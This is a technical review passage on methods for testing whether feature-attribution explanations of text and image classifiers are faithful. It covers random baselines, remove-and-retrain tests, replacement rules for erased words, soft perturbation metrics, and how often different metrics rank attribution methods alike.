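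Random comprehensiveness was higher on the unfamiliar dataset than on the familiar one in ten of 12 cases, but random sufficiency was higher in only four. Attribution methods matched or fell below random in 18 of 120 comparisons on unfamiliar text and six of 60 on familiar text. DeepLift accounts for 13 of these 24 comparisons, and scaled attention for none.

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random selection, which is a sensible minimum. They also suggest that a larger lead over random selection means a more faithful explanation. This is reasonable when comparing methods on the same model and texts, but the two linear models show that it fails when comparing across models.

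Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, divided each score by the random score. They tested eight attribution methods on texts from the same period as the training data and on later texts. On Yelp, scaled attention had ratios above 2.16 for both metrics in every period, while LIME and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, did no better than random. On later texts, faithfulness didn't consistently fall when the model's accuracy did.

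### The area between two curves after retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, compared explanations with random masking after retraining the model, so that it was familiar with masked text. Their test, Recursive ROAR, works like this:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text and train a new model on the masked texts.
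3. Compute new attributions with the new model, mask another 10%, and repeat until everything is masked.
4. Plot the accuracy or F1 score at each step, and do the same with random masking.

Recomputing the attributions deals with redundancy. If "great" and "liked" both indicate a positive review, the first model may use only "great". Once "great" is masked, the next model has to use "liked", and a faithful attribution will then rank it highly.

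A faithful attribution should make performance fall faster than random masking does. Madsen and colleagues summarise the two curves in one number:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the fully masked level)

Suppose performance is 0.90 with no tokens masked and 0.50 with all of them masked. Masking half the tokens lowers it to 0.80 if they are chosen at random and to 0.60 if they are the ones the explanation ranks as most important. With straight lines between the points, the area between the two curves is 0.10 and the area between the random curve and a horizontal line at 0.50 is 0.25, so RACU is 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%.

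This is a chance-corrected score, but it defines the best result as an immediate fall to the fully masked level, so no search is needed to find the best result. No explanation can quite achieve this, because every curve starts from the unmasked model. With 10% steps and a random curve that falls in a straight line, an explanation that removes all useful information at the first step scores 90%.

Madsen and colleagues tested up to four attribution methods on eight datasets with two kinds of model, an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa, and trained each five times. Of the 56 results, 48 were clearly above random, five were indistinguishable from it and three were clearly below. The SNLI results differed sharply between the models:

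| Method | RACU, LSTM | RACU, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5% | not tested |
| Gradient | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| Input times gradient | −10.7% | 41.0% |
| Integrated gradients | −13.9% | 56.7% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest score for the LSTM and the highest for RoBERTa, so if a method beats random selection on one model, that is weak evidence that it will do so on another. Because the test retrains the model, it also evaluates a type of model rather than the particular model that someone wants to explain.

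RACU can be negative even when the attribution isn't poor, because masking can leak the label. Madsen and colleagues computed the attributions for the correct label, so if "bad" is evidence for a negative review, they mask it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, where its presence now reveals the label. Random masking doesn't cause this leak. They suspect that this happened in bAbI-3, a set of artificial reasoning questions, where integrated gradients had a RACU of −27.9% for RoBERTa. RACU also becomes unstable if the fully masked model performs almost as well as the original, for example because text length predicts the label.

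### Explanations that lose to random selections

More recent studies have found many explanations that don't score better than random ones. In Zhao and Aletras's 2023 tests, attributions beat random scores in only 39% of comparisons on normalised comprehensiveness and 35% on normalised sufficiency. Clipping may partly explain these low rates, since two scores clipped to the same value are tied, and ties don't count as beating random.

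Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions for seven language models on four English datasets. When they deleted the words outside the rationale, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 cases. They call such explanations "anti-faithful" and warn that these explanations mislead users. Fourteen of the 18 cases involved gradient attributions, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

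That label is too strong for some of the 18. Nine had win rates between 45% and 50%, while Basu and Chakraborty call win rates of 50% to 55% "near-random". Over 500 texts, random explanations would average between about 47.5% and 52.5%. The clearest failure was the gradient attribution for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, at 29.5%. The gradient attribution for Llama 3.1 had a win rate of 97.2% on the same dataset, so the method doesn't fail for every model.

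They also applied the comparison to steps in the written reasoning of ten newer models. They counted a raw ERASER-style score above 0.5 or a win rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness. The two criteria disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score passed its threshold. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering common-sense questions, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost any steps changed the answer, and the steps marked as important usually mattered less than random ones.

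Other recent results are much better. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested integrated gradients on OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through only some of its parts. In answers to 120 questions, the attributions beat random orders for 91% of generated tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. Nguyen used only five random orders per token, which is too few to judge a single attribution but enough for an average over many tokens.

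## Choosing how text is erased and how much

Evaluators use the same replacement rule for an explanation and its random baselines, so comparing their scores can't show whether the rule itself distorts them. Distortion is likely, because a text with missing or masked words is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The model still produces an output for such a text, but that output may have little to do with what the model learned.

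### What can take the place of a word

An evaluator can remove "superb" from "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" in at least six ways. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the model gives the full sentence a 0.90 probability of being "positive".

| Replacement rule | What the classifier gets | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the sentence without its last word | 0.35 | 0.55 |
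| Mask token | a special symbol in the last place | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Zero vector | zeros instead of the numbers that represent the word | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Attention masking | the full sentence, but the network can't read the last word | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Marginalising | several sentences, each with a different last word | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual rewriting | "The plot is thin but the acting is dreadful" | 0.04 | 0.86 |

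To marginalise, the evaluator uses a language model to generate candidate words for the gap, then averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by each word's probability. If the candidates are "great" (0.6) and "poor" (0.4), and the classifier outputs 0.88 and 0.05 for the resulting sentences, the average is 0.55.

What these drops measure depends on the erasure method. Marginalising measures how much "superb" adds to what the rest of the sentence already suggests. Rewriting measures how far the output moves when opposite evidence replaces "superb", so its drop is the largest.

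### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues raised the usual objection to erasure. When performance falls, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unusual input that erasure creates.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection incomplete. They argue that the cause of a drop is clear for a single trained model, because only the features changed. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

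Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurs in the dictionary. Suppose one training run happens to score this input 0.50 for "positive" and another scores it 0.80. A word that scores 0.95 in both runs then has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 in the first and 0.15 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

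Hase and colleagues compared the first five rules in the table. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, erased a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured accuracy. Every rule erased the same tokens, so the researchers took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less like the training data. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and attention masking. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule.

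Accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Masks preserve the length of the text and the positions of the remaining words, whereas deletion changes both, so deletion may lower accuracy partly because it removes this information. Marginalising did badly even though it is meant to produce plausible text, perhaps because the proposed words added false evidence. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text with many mask tokens, so the good result for masks may not apply to models that weren't.

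### Training the model on masked text

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on erased inputs to make them familiar. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On erased texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacement rules.

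It also changed the scores of explanations. These are sufficiency scores on SNLI in difference form, where lower is better:

| Explanation method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many random selections | −0.015 | 0.154 |
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 |
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.438 | 0.329 |

Hase and colleagues tested eight methods on this dataset, and five of the 28 pairs of methods changed order between the two models. Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, beat LIME on the ordinary model but lost to it on the other. LIME's lead over integrated gradients shrank from 0.238 to 0.058.

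Most comprehensiveness scores also got worse. On BoolQ, the score of the best of many random selections fell from 0.558 to 0.316. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. But the new training may also have changed what the model relies on. A model trained to predict the label from fragments learns to use secondary evidence, so removing the main evidence lowers its confidence less. In that case, the lower score partly reflects the change in the model.

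This remedy therefore suits people about to train a model, but it doesn't help explain one already in use. It also covers sufficiency better than comprehensiveness, because the masked copies keep at most half the tokens, while the comprehensiveness tests in the same study keep 50%, 80%, 90% or 95%.

### Retraining after erasure

Hooker and colleagues instead train a new model for each erasure. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), computes the attributions only once, with the original model, unlike the recursive version that Madsen and colleagues based on it. The evaluator removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test inputs, and lower accuracy after retraining means a better attribution.

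Retraining takes most of the computing time. Hooker and colleagues retrain five times for each method and removal level, so comparing eight methods at five levels would mean training 200 models. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is removed.

ROAR scores come from retrained models. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, therefore concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it finds the features the original model used, which may be different.

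*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample based on this difference. An input has two independent on/off features, and the label always equals the first, but the model under test relies on the second. A faithful attribution ranks the second feature highest, yet after ROAR removes that feature, the retrained model still predicts the label from the first with 100% accuracy. An attribution that always ranks the first feature highest, whatever the model, reduces accuracy to 50%, so ROAR scores it higher even though it contains no information about the model. A model that relied on the second feature would be useless in this example, but real data often contain several good cues, and a model may use only some of them.

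ROAR also gives better scores to some shapes of removed region than to others. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds, without using the model to choose which pixels to remove.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
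| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

They then smoothed the attributions of several methods with two standard image filters. The filters don't use the model or the image, so they can't add information about the model. Across three datasets, smoothing still improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other, though some differences were small.

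The rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias than the filters, because smoothing can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information. Some smoothed attributions may therefore really have ranked the pixels better. The equivalent problem for text arises with random baselines, when whole sentences are compared with scattered words, and the solution is also to compare selections of the same shape.

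A related test, remove and debias (ROAD), reduces the clues that erasure leaves behind. If the evaluator paints removed pixels black, the outline of the black area can reveal the class. ROAD instead fills the area with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus some noise, which makes the outline harder to see. Smooth attributions still tend to score better, however. In the same experiment, smoothing improved the ROAD score in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

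### Rewriting the text

Some researchers avoid broken sentences by replacing the important words with other words that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model, the editor, for this purpose:

1. An attribution method ranks the words by how strongly they favour the predicted class over the runner-up.
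2. The evaluator masks the top 10%, and the editor fills the gaps with words that should support the runner-up.
3. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the evaluator masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

The score is the average share of masked words, and lower is better. During training, the editor sees the correct label and learns to restore the original words in texts with 5% to 50% of their words masked.

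Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model that predicts the next word. They trained one version on each classification task and used an off-the-shelf version that follows instructions. They counted an altered text as unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of such texts in SST-2 with the off-the-shelf model, for each attribution method used to choose which words to alter. The KernelSHAP method approximates Shapley values.

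| Replacement rule | Gradient norm | Single-token erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (smallest editor) | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Attention masking | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Mask tokens are among the worst rules here, although they were among the best for BERT, so the advice from Hase and colleagues doesn't carry over to this kind of model. The first row shows that rewriting keeps the text familiar. In the second row, deleting the words that KernelSHAP chose produced four times as many unfamiliar texts as deleting those that the gradient norm chose, so a difference between the two methods' scores could come from how unfamiliar the remaining text is.

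For the model trained on the task, the shares were at most 2.3% under every rule, but this offers limited reassurance. About 1% of the original texts exceed the limit by definition, yet only 0.0% to 0.5% of the texts with mask tokens did, so the model has probably lost some of its ability to detect odd text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that training on a single task has this effect.

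Rewriting needs a capable editor and, for long texts, a lot of computation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor might learn to exploit the classifier's shortcuts. For example, if a classifier treats the word "Oscar" as positive, the editor could change a prediction by inserting it, whatever the masked words meant. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh have so far tested the method only on classification.

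### How much the rule changes rankings

A linear model is enough to show that the best attribution depends on the replacement rule. If feature i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, and the evaluator replaces the value with bᵢ, then:

drop in output = wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose a linear model has two features with weights 0.1 and 0.3 and values 4 and 1. Replacing the values with zero lowers the output by 0.40 and 0.30 respectively, so the first feature should rank higher. Replacing them with typical values of 3.5 and 0.2 lowers it by 0.05 and 0.24, so the second feature should rank higher. Both rankings are valid because they compare the input with different references.

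In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) argue that the way features are erased affects which attribution methods score best on the deletion metric. In a linear model, if the evaluator replaces features with zero, the best order is by weight times value, which four methods produce, including integrated gradients and gradient times input. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that plain gradients are then optimal, but their proof has a sign reversed. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, which increases the output if the weight is positive, so adding noise to the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. The main conclusion still holds because the two erasure rules require different orders.

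Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking by deletion changed greatly with the replacement rule. Their ranking by insertion was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. They suspect that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly bring the image back close to the training data.

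None of the existing rules they tested both removed information well and kept images familiar. Generated infill doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an infill model will replace the snow with more snow, and the output won't change. The same can happen in text when a language model replaces "superb" with "great". They instead construct a separate replacement image for each classifier, one that produces almost no activity in the layer before the output. This achieved a better compromise between removing information and keeping images familiar, but they don't test an equivalent for text.

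In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues measured the disagreement by ranking nine attribution methods and three dummy ones with the same metric while replacing pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random values. For pixel flipping, another name for deletion, Kendall's tau between two such rankings was sometimes below 0.2. A tau of 0.2 means that about 26 of the 66 pairs of methods changed order. A metric that removes square patches was much more stable, with every tau above 0.85. Stassin and colleagues recommend reporting results for several replacement rules.

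Whether different ways of erasing text rank attribution methods similarly depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared seven erasure rules: three editors, deletion, attention masking, and two special tokens. For the model trained on the task, the rankings under all seven rules had high Spearman correlations with each other, but for the off-the-shelf model, only the three editors gave similar rankings.

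They take this as a reason to prefer rewriting. It shows that rewriting gives repeatable rankings, but the editors all learned the same task in the same way, so they could share errors. Ties also complicate the comparison. On SST-2, the editors changed the off-the-shelf model's prediction in only 22% to 35% of texts, whichever attribution method was used. Each method therefore reached the 50% limit on most texts and tied with the others that did, so the correlation depends mainly on the remaining texts.

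An evaluator can repeat the test with two or three erasure rules and check whether the same attribution method scores best each time. For a classifier based on BERT, mask tokens, attention masking and deletion are reasonable choices. For an off-the-shelf language model, one of the rules should be rewriting, and the evaluator should report how many unfamiliar texts each attribution method produces.

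### Soft perturbation

The tests so far use attribution scores only to rank the words. Two attributions with the same top two words get the same faithfulness score at a two-word threshold, even if one assigns those words 0.9 and 0.2 and the other assigns 0.5 to both.

Zhao and Aletras use soft perturbation so that the size of the attribution scores affects the result. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, 768 of them in the standard version of BERT. For a token with an attribution score of a, between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each number with probability a and sets the others to zero. The comprehensiveness test does the same with probability 1 − a. If the score is 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps about 691 numbers and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 77.

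They then apply the usual normalisation by the null difference, with an all-zero input as the empty one. Where the floors don't apply:

soft sufficiency = (p(softly kept) − p(zeroed)) / (p(x) − p(zeroed))

soft comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(softly removed)) / (p(x) − p(zeroed))

Higher scores are better for both soft metrics. The evaluator doesn't need to choose a removal threshold, and no word is erased completely unless its attribution score is extreme. Zhao and Aletras also tried adding noise to the numbers and altering the attention weights, but setting numbers to zero at random worked better. In their tests, the soft metrics scored real attributions above random ones more often than the hard metrics did.

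The version for generated text, from *ReAGent*, uses the Hellinger distance. If the next-token probabilities are p₁, p₂, … for the original text and q₁, q₂, … for the altered one, the distance is:

H = √(½ × [(√p₁ − √q₁)² + (√p₂ − √q₂)² + …])

Soft comprehensiveness is the distance caused by soft removal, divided by the distance caused by zeroing the whole input. Soft sufficiency is 1 minus the same ratio for the softly kept text, with a floor of zero. For the film-review classifier, suppose the zeroed input gets 0.50 for "positive", the softly kept text 0.82 and the softly removed text 0.60:

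| Metric | Probability version | Hellinger version |
|---|---|---|
| Soft sufficiency | 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.082 / 0.325 = 0.75 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 | 0.255 / 0.325 = 0.79 |

Huang and Chan describe this version as keeping or zeroing each whole token with a probability set by the token's score, which makes it less soft than the original. In every sample, some words are zero vectors, one of the replacements less familiar to BERT.

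### Why high scores win

Soft perturbation can give a perfect score to an attribution that doesn't distinguish between tokens. If every token has an attribution score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test removes all of it, so the attribution gets a perfect 1 on both metrics.

This may explain one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news article whose tokens all got similar scores from integrated gradients. The hard metrics couldn't separate this attribution from a random one, while soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for the random scores. Zhao and Aletras see this gap as a strength of the soft metric, but similar scores give little information about which tokens matter, and uniformly high ones would produce the same gap whatever the model relied on.

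Huang and Chan observed the fault in a larger test on IMDB film reviews, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column gives the expected number of words that the sufficiency test keeps. Value zeroing scores a token by how much the output changes when the token's internal representation is set to zero. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Attribution | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness | Expected words kept |
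|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 0.013 | 62 |
| Random | 0.132 | 0.005 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.005 | 18 |
| DeepLift | 0.087 | 0.006 | 20 |
| Plain gradients | 0.087 | 0.006 | 21 |
| Input times gradient | 0.086 | 0.006 | 19 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 0.004 | 17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 0.004 | 8 |

Random scores come second on soft sufficiency because they keep about four times as many words as the gradient methods. The ranking by soft sufficiency closely follows the number of words kept. Of the 28 pairs of attributions, 23 are in the same order on both, four are in opposite orders and one is tied.

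### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power, α, before the test. They choose α separately for each attribution so that the average score, and therefore the expected share of words kept, equals a target:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = target share

Suppose a text has four words and the target is 0.40. One attribution gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.80. Another gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.30.

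| Original scores | α | New scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | about 4.4 | 0.63, 0.38, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | about 0.65 | 0.93, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.40 |

Both attributions now keep 1.6 words on average, so neither gains from higher scores overall. This also closes the loophole for constant scores below 1. If every word has a score of 0.8, each gets a probability of 0.40, which is the same as masking at random.

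The power keeps the words in the same order but changes the ratios between their scores. In the first attribution, the ratio of the top score to the bottom one rises from 1.3 to 3. In the second, it falls from 9 to about 4. The test therefore uses scores that differ from those the method produced.

Raising a score of exactly 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so if an attribution gives half the words a score of 0, no power can keep more than half the text. An evaluator could first move all scores slightly away from 0 and 1, but should do so in the same way for every method.

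Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and report the area under the resulting curve. They average 15 random samples at each of the 19 targets, so each metric takes 285 runs of the model for every text and attribution, or more if they evaluate several generated tokens.

### Where random scores still win

The corrected metrics were applied to three classification and two text-generation datasets, using Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The table gives the averages over the five datasets, and higher scores are better.

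| Attribution | Sufficiency, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLift | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
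| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

The correction works for sufficiency, where random scores fall from second place to last on both models. It works less well for comprehensiveness. Random scores beat three of the eight methods on Llama and two on Mistral, where they also tie with integrated gradients. On SST-2 with Mistral, they have the highest comprehensiveness, at 0.466.

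BoolQ strongly affects the Llama averages. Its comprehensiveness scores range from 1.56 to 2.40, which the Hellinger version allows, while every score on the other four datasets is below 0.82. Without BoolQ, value zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567) lead, DeepLift is third, and Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth with 0.550. Random scores drop to 0.502 and beat only ReAGent.

Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in tuning. Huang and Chan used these same metrics to choose how many network layers it uses for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. Its lead in comprehensiveness on Mistral is only 0.003, so a small gain from tuning could account for it.

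On sufficiency, Huang and Chan report that attributions generally beat random scores only when the test keeps more than half of the words. They can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions rank the wrong words highest. The ordinary deletion and insertion tests use only the ranking, and on the three classification datasets, random scores had the worst average on Llama. This suggests that the rankings contain some information, which soft comprehensiveness often fails to detect.

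Huang and Chan acknowledge that Grad-ELLM, which spreads its scores over many words, is better suited to the soft metrics than to tests based on ranking. They add that equalising the number of words doesn't make the inputs natural, because the test still alters the numbers that represent the words. They suggest combining equalisation with replacements that preserve meaning, but haven't tested this.

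## Measuring whether metrics rank methods alike

An evaluator who has fixed the replacement rule and the removal thresholds still has several metrics to choose from. The choice matters only if the metrics rank the explanation methods differently.

Whether metrics rank methods alike is a separate question from whether the methods agree with each other. Two methods disagree if they mark different tokens as important for the same output. Krishna and colleagues documented such disagreement in 2022, which led Barr, Fatsi and colleagues to ask in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) whether the metrics disagree too. Neither kind of disagreement implies the other. Two methods can mark completely different tokens while every metric ranks the same one higher. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank two methods in opposite orders when the methods differ in only one token.

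### From scores to rank correlations

To test whether metrics agree, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Run every explanation method on the same model and inputs.
2. Score every explanation with every metric.
3. Average each method's scores over the dataset, or keep the inputs separate.
4. Rank the methods from best to worst under each metric.
5. Compute a rank correlation for each pair of metrics.

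The table gives invented average scores for four methods on 500 texts, with ranks in brackets. Higher is better for comprehensiveness, and lower is better in the other two columns.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, difference form | Share of tokens erased before a decision flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 (1) | 0.11 (2) | 0.20 (1) |
| B | 0.45 (2) | 0.08 (1) | 0.31 (3) |
| C | 0.38 (3) | 0.22 (4) | 0.24 (2) |
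| D | 0.30 (4) | 0.15 (3) | 0.40 (4) |

The metrics correlate as follows:

| Metrics compared | Pairs in the same order | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and decision flip | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency and decision flip | 3 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average rho is 0.47, which describes none of the three comparisons, so it is better to report all of them.

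### Four statistics with similar names

Studies of metric agreement don't all compute the same thing:

| Statistic | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Correlation over methods, using dataset averages | The two metrics favour the same methods on this dataset |
| Correlation over methods, on one input | The two metrics favour the same methods for this input |
| Correlation over inputs, for one method | The two metrics give that method its best scores on the same inputs |
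| Krippendorff's alpha over inputs, for one metric | The metric ranks the methods in the same order on every input |

Correlation over inputs is the easiest to misread, because it doesn't compare methods. Suppose that under one metric, method A scores 0.8 on the first text and 0.4 on the second, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.2. Under another metric, A scores 0.3 and 0.7, and B scores 0.1 and 0.5. Both metrics rank A above B on both texts. But for each method, the correlation between the two metrics' scores over the texts is −1, because the first metric gives the first text's explanation the higher score and the second metric gives the second text's explanation the higher score.

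Two metrics can also correlate strongly over inputs even if they rank the methods in opposite orders. This can happen when both depend on how far the model's output can move on a given input, as many erasure scores do (see the limits of AOPC).

### Dataset averages and single inputs

Two metrics can agree on a whole dataset while disagreeing on most of its texts. Suppose each metric ranks method A above method B on 60 of 100 texts, so that A ranks higher more often under both. If their rankings are independent, they agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the texts, barely above the 50% expected from random rankings. If the 40 texts where the first metric ranks B higher don't overlap with the 40 where the second does, the metrics agree on only 20 texts.

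Two metrics can also rank two methods the same way on every text and disagree on the average. Suppose that under both metrics, method A leads method B by 0.02 on each of nine texts, and B leads on a tenth. If B's lead is 0.10 under one metric and 0.30 under the other, A has the higher average under the first and B under the second. So although one metric ranked LIME first on the film-review sentence and another ranked it last, this doesn't show how those metrics would rank LIME over a dataset.

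Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a single metric ranks the methods from one input to the next:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every input and about 0 if the rankings are random. Suppose comprehensiveness ranks four methods on three texts like this:

| Text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
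| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ranks of the same method, which is 1.67. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the 12 ranks in the table, which is 2.73. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.67 / 2.73 = 0.39.

When there are no ties, alpha equals r + (1 − r) / N, where r is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings on pairs of inputs and N is the number of ranks in the table. Here r is 0.33 and N is 12. With hundreds of inputs, the second term almost disappears, so alpha is practically equal to r.

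A low alpha therefore means that the ranking on one input is a poor guide to the ranking on the next. It doesn't mean that the ranking over the whole dataset is unreliable, because averaging removes much of the noise. If an evaluator averages the ranks over m inputs, and then does the same with m new inputs of the same kind, the expected correlation between the two sets of averages is approximately:

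m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

| Average correlation between two inputs (r) | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A metric with an alpha of 0.10 is almost useless for choosing the best explanation of a single text, but with 500 texts it can rank the methods very consistently, though not necessarily correctly.

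### Studies on images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took alpha from psychological testing, where it measures whether different examiners give the same person similar marks. They treat the network as the person being tested, the attribution methods as the tests and each image as an examiner.

The study used one small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. It compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the model. It scored them with AOPC, erasing either the most or the least important pixels first, and with the correlation between attribution scores and output drops, called faithfulness in the paper. It ran each metric with two rules for replacing erased pixels.

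Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics can be unreliable on individual images and don't measure the same underlying property. In an earlier version of the paper, Harborne, Tomsett and colleagues (2019) also report that an image's class influences a method's scores, which leads to inconsistent rankings on individual images.

They test whether metrics agree by correlating the metrics' scores across images, for one attribution method at a time. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the metrics would choose different methods. Noise in the faithfulness scores may also have lowered it. To save computation, they estimated faithfulness from 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, so each score is a correlation over 100 points, with a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero.

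In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on a much larger scale. They used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs. They trained small networks for the simplest images and used ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, for the rest. The study covered at least 14 attribution methods and more than a dozen metrics, including deletion, insertion and infidelity.

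Most correlations between metrics were low, and so was alpha for most metrics. Alpha tended to be highest on the two simplest datasets, and no erasure metric was consistently better than the others. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that comparisons over a whole dataset need proper statistical tests, which fits the table above. With 256 images, even an alpha of 0.10 would give a correlation of about 0.97 between the average ranks from two samples.

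For each method, Gevaert and colleagues compute the correlation between two metrics over images, then average these correlations over methods. On ImageNet, deletion scores using a constant colour correlated at 0.85 with deletion scores using random values, from which they infer that different versions of a metric are largely redundant. But Stassin and colleagues found that changing the replacement rule can greatly reorder the methods. Although the two studies used different models and methods, their findings would be compatible even on the same data, because two versions of a metric can rank images similarly for each method and still rank the methods differently.

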